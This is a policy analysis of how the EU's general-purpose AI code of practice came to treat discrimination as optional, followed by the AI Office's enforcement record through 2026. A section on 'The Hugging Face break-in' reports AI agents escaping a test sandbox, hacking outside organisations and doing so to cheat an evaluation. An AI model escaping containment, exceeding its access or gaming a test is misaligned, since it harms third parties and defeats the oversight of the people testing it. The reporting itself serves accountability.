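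Some of the nine people who wrote the chapter on systemic risk had experience with rights. Ziosi had published research on bias in predictive policing, and Schaake had worked on technology and human rights in Parliament. But neither was a lawyer, and both law professors were in the copyright group. The main dispute was about the meaning of a legal definition, so the Office's legal advice to the chairs may have mattered a great deal, which makes the Office's influence on the result hard to measure.

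### Separate workshops for the companies

After each draft, participants answered a survey and met in their working groups. The first draft drew 354 written responses and the second 336. Participants had from 19 December 2024 to 15 January 2025 to comment on the second draft, and 19 days to comment on the third. Such short deadlines are easier for a company with a policy department to meet than for a small charity.

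Providers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office planned the first for mid-October 2024, a month before the first draft of the code. The chairs openly listed these workshops as part of the process, along with meetings with member states and the European Parliament.

The workshops made sense because the companies know which tests they can run, and a voluntary code is useless if none of them signs it. But the workshops also gave the companies a second channel that an equality organisation did not have. It's hard to say what they achieved with it on rights, because the chairs often attributed changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, and they did not cite feedback as the reason for dropping discrimination.

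### Discrimination in four versions

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. It contained six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic:

- cyber offence
- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies"

A provider would therefore have had to assess discrimination whatever it thought of its own model. Assessing other risks to rights was voluntary. The draft said signatories "may identify further systemic risks" and gave large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance as examples. The chairs had not yet decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, and asked the participants.

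The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) considered the compulsory wording still too narrow. It objected to "large-scale" because companies might neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination exists to protect, and to "illegal" because it is not yet clear exactly how equality law applies to these models.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) still commits signatories to treating large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, but describes it much more fully. The description mentions models that make important automated decisions about large numbers of people, and models that pass a discriminatory pattern on to many products. It leaves out deliberate misuse, such as using a model to write racist job adverts, but would have covered a model that ranked minority applicants lower without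 anyone intending it.

The second draft also strengthened the rule for other rights by changing "may identify" to "commit to considering". Signatories now had to consider privacy, surveillance, abuse material and non-consensual images when looking for additional systemic risks. Providers also had to define a level they would regard as unacceptable for every risk they identified.

The rules on discrimination never got stronger than this. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, lists only four risks that providers must assess. It puts discrimination in a separate appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, free expression, abuse material and non-consensual images.

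Critics called these risks "optional", which is nearly right. The third draft stated that providers "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, so a company could not ignore a risk it knew its model posed. But it had to select the risk only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and it had to consult the appendix only "as appropriate". A company that never looked for discrimination would probably not foresee it, and so would not have to select it.

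The final version of July 2025, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, restores part of what the third draft removed and drops the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It lists five types of risk, taken from the Act's definition, including "risks to fundamental rights". When signatories compile their list of possible risks, they "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes risks to non-discrimination, privacy and free expression, as well as abuse material and non-consensual images.

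| Version | Discrimination | Other risks to rights | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory | Voluntary | "will treat"; "may identify" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory | Provider must consider them | "commit to treating"; "commit to considering" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Provider considers it as appropriate | The same as discrimination | "for potential consideration" |
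| Final code, July 2025 | Provider must consider it, then decide | The same as discrimination | "will draw upon" |

The final code protects privacy and free expression more strongly than the first draft did, and only its protection against discrimination became weaker.

The code gives full treatment to one right in the EU Charter, intellectual property, which has its own chapter. The Act requires every provider to have a copyright policy, so the chairs had a specific duty to work from, but they had nothing comparable for equality.

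### What a signatory has to do

Under the final code, a provider of one of the most advanced models must identify the model's systemic risks before release, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the process from the start. Almost all of the difference in how the code treats cyberattacks and discrimination is in the first step, when the provider identifies the risks.

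Cyber offence is one of the code's four "specified" risks, so every signatory must assess it. The provider must work out how an attack could happen, test the model with the best available methods, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring the risk after release. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, such as being able to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software without help. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model.

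Discrimination has to get onto the list first. Take the chatbot from earlier, which gives vaguer legal advice to users whose names suggest that they belong to an ethnic minority. The provider would have to:

1. compile a list of risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, drawing on the examples in the code, which include non-discrimination
2. examine the nature and the sources of each risk on that list
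3. decide which of them are systemic risks that the model really poses

At the first of these steps, the provider must consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including complaints and incidents. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. If the panel published a warning about biased legal advice, every signatory would have to consider it.

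A provider is most likely to exclude discrimination at the second step. The code's three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk are the conditions in the Act's definition, so the chatbot's provider could argue that bias is not "specific" to advanced capabilities.

The code then lists six "contributing" characteristics. Several of them, such as harm that happens fast, sets off a chain reaction or is caused by a few people, describe an attack better than they describe discrimination, which usually builds up slowly through many small decisions. But another characteristic is that the risk grows with the number of users, and a popular chatbot plainly fits that. The code's list of possible sources of risk also supports counting discrimination, because it includes "discriminatory bias" and "disregard for fundamental rights".

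If a provider concludes that bias in its chatbot is a systemic risk, it must treat that bias almost as seriously as the risk of a cyberattack. To test for it, the provider could send the chatbot thousands of pairs of questions that differ only in the user's name, and count how often each answer mentions a benefit the user is entitled to. The people who run the tests need expertise in the subject, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Under the code, 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too.

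Providers have more freedom in deciding how much discrimination is acceptable than they have for the four specified risks. They must use tiers for those four, but for other risks they may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This makes sense because levels of hacking skill are easy to describe, while it would be odd to define a tier of acceptable racial discrimination.

If the provider concludes that the bias is not systemic, nearly all of these requirements no longer apply. It must still describe to the Office how it looked for risks to fundamental rights, and keep a record of its key decisions in case the Office asks for them. The Office can therefore check whether the provider considered discrimination at all.

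| | Cyberattacks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's list | Always | If the provider finds that it is a systemic risk |
| Scenarios, tests and estimates | Always | Only if it is on the list |
| Standard for what is acceptable | Measurable tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| What the Office receives | Full results | How the provider looked for it, and full results if it is on the list |
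| First report of a serious incident | Within 5 days for a serious breach | Within 15 days for a breach of EU law that protects rights |

The last row applies whatever the provider decided earlier. A company that learns its model led to unlawful discrimination serious enough to be an incident under the Act must report it, even if the company never put discrimination on its list. But someone has to notice the discrimination first, and a company that ran no bias tests will probably notice it later than one that did.

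Providers must always assess four risks and are expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Summaries of the code tend to understate or overstate the difference between these two kinds of risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) accurately presents identification as compiling a list from all five types of risk, but is less clear about the special position of the four.

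One of the four risks, harmful manipulation, also touches on rights. It covers persuasion and deception that could undermine fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". A chatbot that targeted elderly users to sell them bad investments could fall under it. The chatbot with the vague legal advice would not, because it does not try to change what anyone believes or does.

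### The protests of March 2025

The third draft provoked objections within days. CDT accused the chairs of reading the Act too narrowly in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to defend human rights, wrote that the changes made things easier for providers and undermined fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, complained in a statement that the draft had downgraded the assessment of discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy to "optional".

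The civil society participants then wrote a joint letter, which CDT (2025) published at the end of March. The code is meant to serve until the EU has a formal technical standard for these models, and the signatories feared that a code that included rights only for information would be a poor basis for that standard. They also argued that the chairs had departed from international consensus. 5Rights Foundation's copy of the letter, *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025), cites the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which includes risks to fundamental rights among those that general-purpose models can pose.

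That comparison was awkward for the chairs, because Bengio had led the international report and Privitera had been one of its main writers. But it isn't decisive, since a scientific report can cover every risk researchers take seriously, while the code had to follow a legal definition that contains the word "specific".

The politicians' objection carried more weight because it came from people who had negotiated the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* cites a public letter from the lead negotiators to Virkkunen. They argued that a voluntary code could not narrow a law that the Parliament and the member states had agreed. By 25 March the news service MLex was reporting the legislators' "great concern". The negotiators' recollections do not bind a court, but they are evidence that the words "fundamental rights" in the definition were meant to have an effect.

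### Were the chairs' reasons good ones?

The chairs said they shortened the list to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because the risks they removed, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". A further reason, measurability, appears in the criteria they had published with the second draft.

The text of the Act partly supported the chairs on specificity. Its definition of systemic risk includes the word "specific", and the recital on bias and discrimination that CDT relied on cannot remove it. But the chairs applied the word unevenly. People ran manipulation campaigns with crude automated accounts long before there were advanced models, and criminals write malware without any AI. Manipulation and cyber offence are on the list because capable models make them much worse. Under this looser reading of "specific", discrimination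 could qualify too.

The chairs did not spell out the better argument for their position. Models clearly get better at hacking as they become more capable, but it is much less clear that they become more biased. If they do not, a duty that falls only on the most advanced models is a poor way to deal with discrimination. Whether bias grows with capability is a factual question, however, and a company could only settle it for its own model by testing.

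The chairs of the three systemic-risk groups kept to the strict reading until the end. In a statement accompanying the final code, they urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission did that, most providers could easily rule out discrimination at the second step. The statement also recommends more technical staff, a unit to follow the latest research, and better protection for whistleblowers, but it makes no recommendation about expertise in rights.

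Measurability is the weakest of the three reasons. The second draft's test was whether a risk "can be meaningfully assessed at the level of model providers", using existing methods or ones that someone could reasonably develop. Discrimination passed that test in December 2024, since the chairs kept it on the list. Loss of control stayed on the list even though methods for measuring it are newer and more disputed than those for measuring bias in language models, which researchers have done for years. The Act doesn't make measurability a condition either. Providers must assess "possible systemic risks", including those that are hard to measure.

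The chairs explained in the third draft that tiers might not suit every risk, and they made tiers compulsory only for the four listed risks. The final code solves this practical difficulty by allowing criteria other than tiers. The chairs could have made the same exception for discrimination and kept it on the list.

The chairs' argument about overlap with other laws is weaker now than when they made it, because the omnibus has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The chairs also named data protection law and the Digital Services Act, but neither is designed to make a developer correct a biased model for all the businesses that build on it.

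The Act also has no exception for risks that other laws already cover. Hacking a hospital and building a chemical weapon are crimes throughout the EU, yet both remain on the list. The overlap argument supports a lighter assessment of discrimination in the general-purpose model, on the understanding that someone will check the hiring tool later, but it doesn't support leaving the first assessment to the provider's discretion.

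### What the industry wanted

The published industry comments do not show companies lobbying against provisions on discrimination in particular. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, welcomes some changes but calls other provisions "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". It argues generally that companies have limited resources for managing risk and should not spend them on measures with no clear benefit. This argument could apply equally to tests for bias and to paperwork on cyberattacks.

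Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* criticised the list of four risks for a different reason. The company hosts models that anyone can download, and it thought that compulsory assessment of these risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It wanted the code to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predictions about technology years ahead, and rights groups would have agreed at least on that point.

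The large companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign. Several had said they would not accept the second draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The Commission, for its part, could impose its own common rules if the code was inadequate or not ready by 2 August 2025. The chairs were writing for both the companies and the Commission, and a shorter compulsory list was an obvious concession to the companies. They may not have meant it as one, since experts concerned mainly with the most advanced models would also be expected to read "specific" strictly.

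The politicians Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei, who had been one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, welcomed the final text as a timely and practical framework, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

### Who signed, and do they test for discrimination?

The online summary *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, and that Meta had refused. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

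Whether a company signs the code's safety and security chapter matters less for risks to rights than it may seem. The chapter is one way of complying with the Act (European Commission, 2025), and a company that refuses to sign must still assess systemic risks under Article 55. Meta, which refused, has no list of four risks to follow and would have to show by some other method that it had dealt with risks to fundamental rights. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance either.

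The companies' public documents from 2025 suggest that they test for bias but keep that testing separate from their main risk management. Discrimination was not a category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 or in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised that September. OpenAI's framework tracked three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that resist control.

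The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 both include results from BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. In a typical question, two people of different ages or ethnic groups are near the scene of a theft, and the right answer is that nobody can tell who did it. The test is useful but narrow, because a model could answer every question correctly and still give worse advice about an eviction to someone with a foreign-sounding name. Neither company attached a risk tier to the results, so a bad score would not by itself have stopped a release.

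These documents may differ from what the companies now send to the AI Office. Under the code, signatories send the Office each framework and model report without redactions, except those required by national security law. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Office could therefore know whether a signatory examined discrimination thoroughly or dismissed it in a paragraph, while an equality body might not.

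## What has the Office done with its powers on each side?

The AI Office has begun to question companies formally about systemic risk, but it has mostly written guidance on fundamental rights. The Commission is reportedly preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other organisations, but no case about a banned practice or discrimination has become public. The difference is partly due to the law's timetable, since the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

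| Date | Systemic risk | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | | Guidelines on prohibited practices |
| February 2026 | | Commission misses its deadline for guidance on high-risk systems |
| 23 June 2026 | | Comments close on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems |
| 31 July 2026 | Commission confirms talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents | |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers over model providers begin | Office starts enforcing the bans and opens a complaint tool |
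| 10 August 2026 | Procedural rules for evaluating models and fining their providers take effect | |
| 24 August 2026 | First requests for information, on security, outside testing and monitoring | In the same week, copyright questions to more than 30 companies |
| October 2026 | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | |
| November 2026 | News of further questions to both companies | Draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments |
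| 2 December 2026 | | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material takes effect |
| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation | |

In its announcements, the Commission credits these acts to "the AI Office" without naming a unit. Going by the division of work announced in 2024, the AI Safety unit would supply the technical questions about models. The Regulation and Compliance unit would presumably write the guidelines and the template, and handle the legal side of any case.

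### What the Office can demand from model providers

Until August 2026 the Office depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same with Mythos. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the Office had its powers, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed. By June Anthropic had offered the cybersecurity agency access, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

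The Office now has four main powers over model providers. It can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and seek a fine (Article 101) (高). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website.

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model either to check whether the provider complies with its duties, when the documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate the systemic risks of one of the most advanced models. If the Office suspected that a chatbot's model gave worse legal advice to people with foreign-sounding names, it would therefore have to argue that this bias is a systemic risk, or at least that the provider had failed to assess it as one. It would not have to make that argument to evaluate a model's hacking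 skills.

The procedural rules are also further along for models than for systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules that took effect on 10 August. They cover how a provider must give technical access to its model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before a fine. The matching rules for cases about AI systems, which would include banned practices, were still a draft when the institute commented on them.

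### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

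In EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple" request for information unanswered, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The Office seems to proceed in similar steps. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing to provide information is punishable even without any other breach.

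Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests. They included some developers of the "most advanced" models but not every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. The questions she described concerned:

- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, through both cybersecurity and physical protection
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
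- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

She later added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Office also required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. The Office therefore probably dealt with more companies over copyright than over security.

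None of the reported questions concerned discrimination, privacy or free expression. The EU Charter also protects copyright, but the Act treats it separately from systemic risk. The Commission has not published the requests, so they may have covered other rights. Mätzler writes that providers of the most advanced models received additional questions on Article 55, and a general question about how a company assesses systemic risk would extend to rights. Monitoring could also reveal that a chatbot treats some users worse, if the company looks for it.

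### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was evaluating, including its flagship, Sol, escaped from a test environment that should have been secure. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the evaluation. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

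These incidents are close to what people mean by loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories of the code of practice must always assess. But it's unclear whether the AI Act applied to the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. That is why, according to Uuk's summary, the New York Times called the OpenAI break-in a murky area for enforcement. The lawyers Constantin mentions think the exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority.

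There are at least three possible answers to the lawyers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one from Bloomberg's sources, who think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the breach is the missing assessment rather than the test itself.

Another possible answer depends on when OpenAI released the models, because the exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market. If Sol was already on sale in July, OpenAI had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks, and it would be odd for that duty to lapse whenever the company ran a test.

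The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent inside Hugging Face's systems was in the real world. OpenAI would answer that it never meant to test the model there, and the Act's definition of such testing seems to assume a deliberate trial. This is probably the weakest of the three arguments.

The research exemption would rarely block a discrimination case, because a biased chatbot harms ordinary users after release. The obstacle for such a case is the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. So even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, the win will do little for the rights mandate.

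### From talks to a possible investigation

By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as the first test of the new powers.

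According to the European Commission, the Office, with help from the scientific panel, asked about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security practices. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A break-in can expose personal data, so the cases could eventually involve privacy, but the published questions are about containment and security.

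On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

### Guidance on fundamental rights

One of the Office's first major pieces of work concerned rights. On 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans began to apply, the Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines on what the bans cover. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show companies and national authorities how the Commission reads each ban.

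Much of the guidance consists of examples. A call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, for instance, but it may detect it in customers' voices, because the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The Commission also expects companies that offer general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable banned uses.

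Guidance on high-risk systems has been slower. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline, according to FoxxeLabs' *Ireland to Host International AI Summit*. It later published a draft on how to classify such systems and took comments until 23 June, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins*. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. For example, a program that sorts CVs by date might be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants is not. Software companies need to know whether their products count as high-risk well before the rules apply, because high-risk products require documentation and bias checks that are hard to add at the end of development.

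The draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments appeared in November 2026. Its questions follow the list in Article 27 and include which groups a system could harm and who will oversee it. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do an assessment, when, and how the assessment relates to providers' duties. The Office plans to turn the final template into an automated tool on its information website, according to Uuk.

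Without the omnibus, deployers would have had to start these assessments on 2 August 2026, more than three months before a draft template existed. The Office had therefore fallen behind the Act's original timetable, and the delay to December 2027 gives it time to catch up. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to try the template. It is too early to know whether rights groups find the questions demanding enough or whether a small council can answer them.

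The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights helped with the template, which makes it the best-documented example of rights experts working with the Office. The template is guidance for deployers, whom national authorities will supervise, so it does not require the Office to investigate anyone.

### The bans and the complaint channels

On 2 August the Office also began to enforce the bans and the transparency duties for the AI systems it supervises. According to the law firm Reed Smith, enforcement of the Act's AI literacy rule, which requires companies to ensure that their staff understand the AI they use, began the same day. In November representatives of the member states compared their experiences with banned practices and market surveillance, so some national authorities have at least begun this work.

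The Office opened three channels for reports, all of them confidential. The European Commission describes them as follows:

- The Complaint Tool is for any person or organisation that wants to report a provider of AI systems under the Office's supervision.
- The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models.
- A separate channel is for companies that build products on a general-purpose model and want to report the model's provider.

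These channels only partly fit the rights mandate. The Complaint Tool takes complaints about providers of *systems*, but the duty that might cover a biased chatbot today applies to *models*. If the same company provides both, the Office could accept the complaint and treat it as evidence about the model.

After four months, the lack of public cases about rights is weak evidence about how the Office is using its powers. Reports are confidential, and the Commission did not name the companies it questioned in August, so it could be examining a banned practice without anyone outside knowing. The Office also supervises few products that are likely to break the bans, since companies that make chatbots rarely sell social scoring systems. Investigations also take time. By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings even over a break-in that OpenAI had confirmed in July.

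The August requests are better evidence of the Office's priorities. Article 55 allowed it to ask about any systemic risk, including risks to rights, but the questions that became public were about security, testing and monitoring. However, the Office sent the requests within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and a regulator equally interested in both mandates might also have asked about those subjects first.

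### Acts that could serve both mandates

Some harms belong to both mandates. Fortune lists sexually explicit material, fake photos and videos, and cyber threats to public infrastructure together as things Brussels wants to track. This list describes the range of the rules but does not show that one team deals with all these harms.

Labels on AI-generated content are one area where the two mandates overlap. They protect individuals from deception and can help voters recognise a fake video of a candidate. According to the European Commission, more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code of practice on these labels by early August. 高 explains that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

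The ban on sexual deepfakes took effect on the same day, and four days later it was too soon for a case. Enforcing the ban will take both technical and legal expertise. The Commission's best-known action on sexual deepfakes came earlier, under a different law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026, it opened an investigation of the platform X after users had made sexualised images of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok.

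Manipulation also falls under both mandates, because the Act bans some forms of it and signatories of the code must assess it as a systemic risk. Suppose a companion chatbot keeps lonely users paying by threatening to "leave" them. The Office could examine the chatbot as a possible banned practice and its model as a possible systemic risk, using the same conversations as evidence. Both advisory bodies have discussed such subjects, but neither has published work on them.

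Risks to elections and children mostly come under the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface regards it as the main framework for ChatGPT's risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights. According to Uuk, she wants the platform team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix, which implies that they had not done so by the autumn of 2026. Apart from enforcement, the Office briefed the advisory forum in November on the EU KIDS Act, an initiative for children.

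No documents show whether safety and rights staff worked together on any of this. They would most likely do so in the mixed case teams described in the July call for staff, but the Commission has not disclosed who sits on those teams.

### Criticism of the pace

高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the blog post. Either way, the Office relied on the company to disclose the break-in.

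Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, thinks the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast developments and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. According to Uuk, he also accused the Commission of neglecting liability, the rules on who pays for damage that AI causes. Better liability rules would serve both mandates, since a company hacked by an AI agent and an applicant rejected by a biased tool could each claim compensation without waiting for a regulator.

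Before enforcement began, civil society groups and researchers urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. In a second appeal to the EU's leaders, an open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain demanded full enforcement and objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about evaluation results or how much computation a company used.

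Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks that better access to models would solve only part of this problem, because some of what companies report as technical findings are really value judgements. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking model. Lena proposes a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements, so that the Office can compare them. Her examples are all about safety, but a provider's decision that bias in its model is not a systemic risk is also a value judgement, and a similar list could make it visible.

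The Commission replies to its critics that the law is strong enough and already in use. EU officials point to the duty to assess and reduce risks, backed by large fines and even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has also urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests. On resources, the Commission can point to the jobs it advertised in July. These points don't fully answer Voss's complaint about speed, since the first requests went out more than a month after the break-in.

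The critics' demands also give the Office little reason to spend more time on rights. Benifei and Voss were reacting to hacking incidents, and the November letter was about dangerous capabilities and loss of control. If the Commission met all the letter's demands, it would have more evaluators and might impose its first fine, but it would not necessarily have anyone testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to members of a minority.

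## Should one regulator hold both tasks?

One regulator should probably hold both tasks for AI models, as long as it reserves staff for fundamental rights and an outside body can challenge its decisions. Research on government agencies suggests that an office with several goals tends to neglect those that are hard to measure. But splitting the office can do more harm than good when the same documents, tests and companies matter for both goals. The AI Office also both regulates AI companies and promotes AI, and the evidence against combining those two tasks is stronger.

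### Why measurable work crowds out other work

Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and someone who does it an agent. In older theories, the agent mostly had a single task, so a stronger reward produced more work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers agents with several tasks. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expect the teacher to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

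In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal sees only a noisy signal of what the agent achieved on each task and pays a rate α for each unit of that signal. The agent's pay therefore depends partly on luck, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for this. If the measurement errors are independent, this compensation costs ½rα²σ² for each task, where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. Rewarding a badly measured task is therefore expensive. But if the principal rewards only the well-measured task, the agent shifts time to it from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when good measures exist for part of the work.

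In a simplified example, an office has 100 working days to divide between two equally valuable tasks, testing models for hacking skills and investigating discrimination. Its superiors can judge the testing well but the investigations badly. The value of each task is 10 times the square root of the days spent on it, so the first days achieve the most. Total value is highest when the office spends 50 days on each task.

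Now the superiors give full credit for results on hacking but only half credit for results on discrimination, because they are unsure what the discrimination results show. An office that wants as much credit as possible moves days to hacking until one more day would earn the same credit on either task. It ends up spending 80 days on hacking and 20 on discrimination.

| Arrangement | Days on hacking / discrimination | Value of hacking work | Value of discrimination work | Total |
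|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 50 / 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| One office, half credit for discrimination | 80 / 20 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| One office, no credit for discrimination | 100 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two offices, no duplicated work | 50 / 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| Two offices, each losing 10 days to duplicated work | 40 / 40 | 63 | 63 | 126 |

With half credit, the total value falls by only 5%, but the value of the work on discrimination falls by 37%. The superiors would not notice, because the credit they award rises from 106 to 112.

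Splitting the office in two restores the best division of time if each new office gets 50 days. However, both offices then have to obtain access to the same model and learn how it works. If this takes each of them more than five days, the total is lower than in the single office with its skewed priorities. The work on discrimination still gains, so someone who cares mainly about rights could reasonably prefer the split anyway.

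A third option is to keep one office and reserve 50 days for work on discrimination. This gives the best division of time without duplicating work. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point about companies, which often restrict how employees spend their time when they can't measure the results.

They also studied how to divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. In their model, one person should be responsible for each task, and the tasks that are hardest to measure should all go to the same person, who then gets weaker rewards and a lighter workload. That seems to favour two offices. But they warn that the model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", because it lets the employer separate tasks freely and leaves out cases where one task helps with another.

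Both of the AI Office's tasks include work that is hard to measure. Whether a model can break into a test network has a yes-or-no answer, while discrimination may appear only when many conversations are compared, and people disagree about what equal treatment requires. But hacking tests are meant to prevent attacks, and nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. Researchers also have more established tests for bias than for loss of control. The theory therefore predicts that the office will neglect much of its rights work and some of its work on systemic risk.

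### What happened at the US Forest Service

Biber (2009), a law professor, applied this theory to American government agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. Congress can't pay an agency by results, but it can cut the agency's budget or call its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber predicts that an agency will do too little about a goal that is hard to measure and competes with a measurable one. If the goals support each other, work on one also advances the other. The prediction holds even if the staff are diligent and industry has no influence over them.

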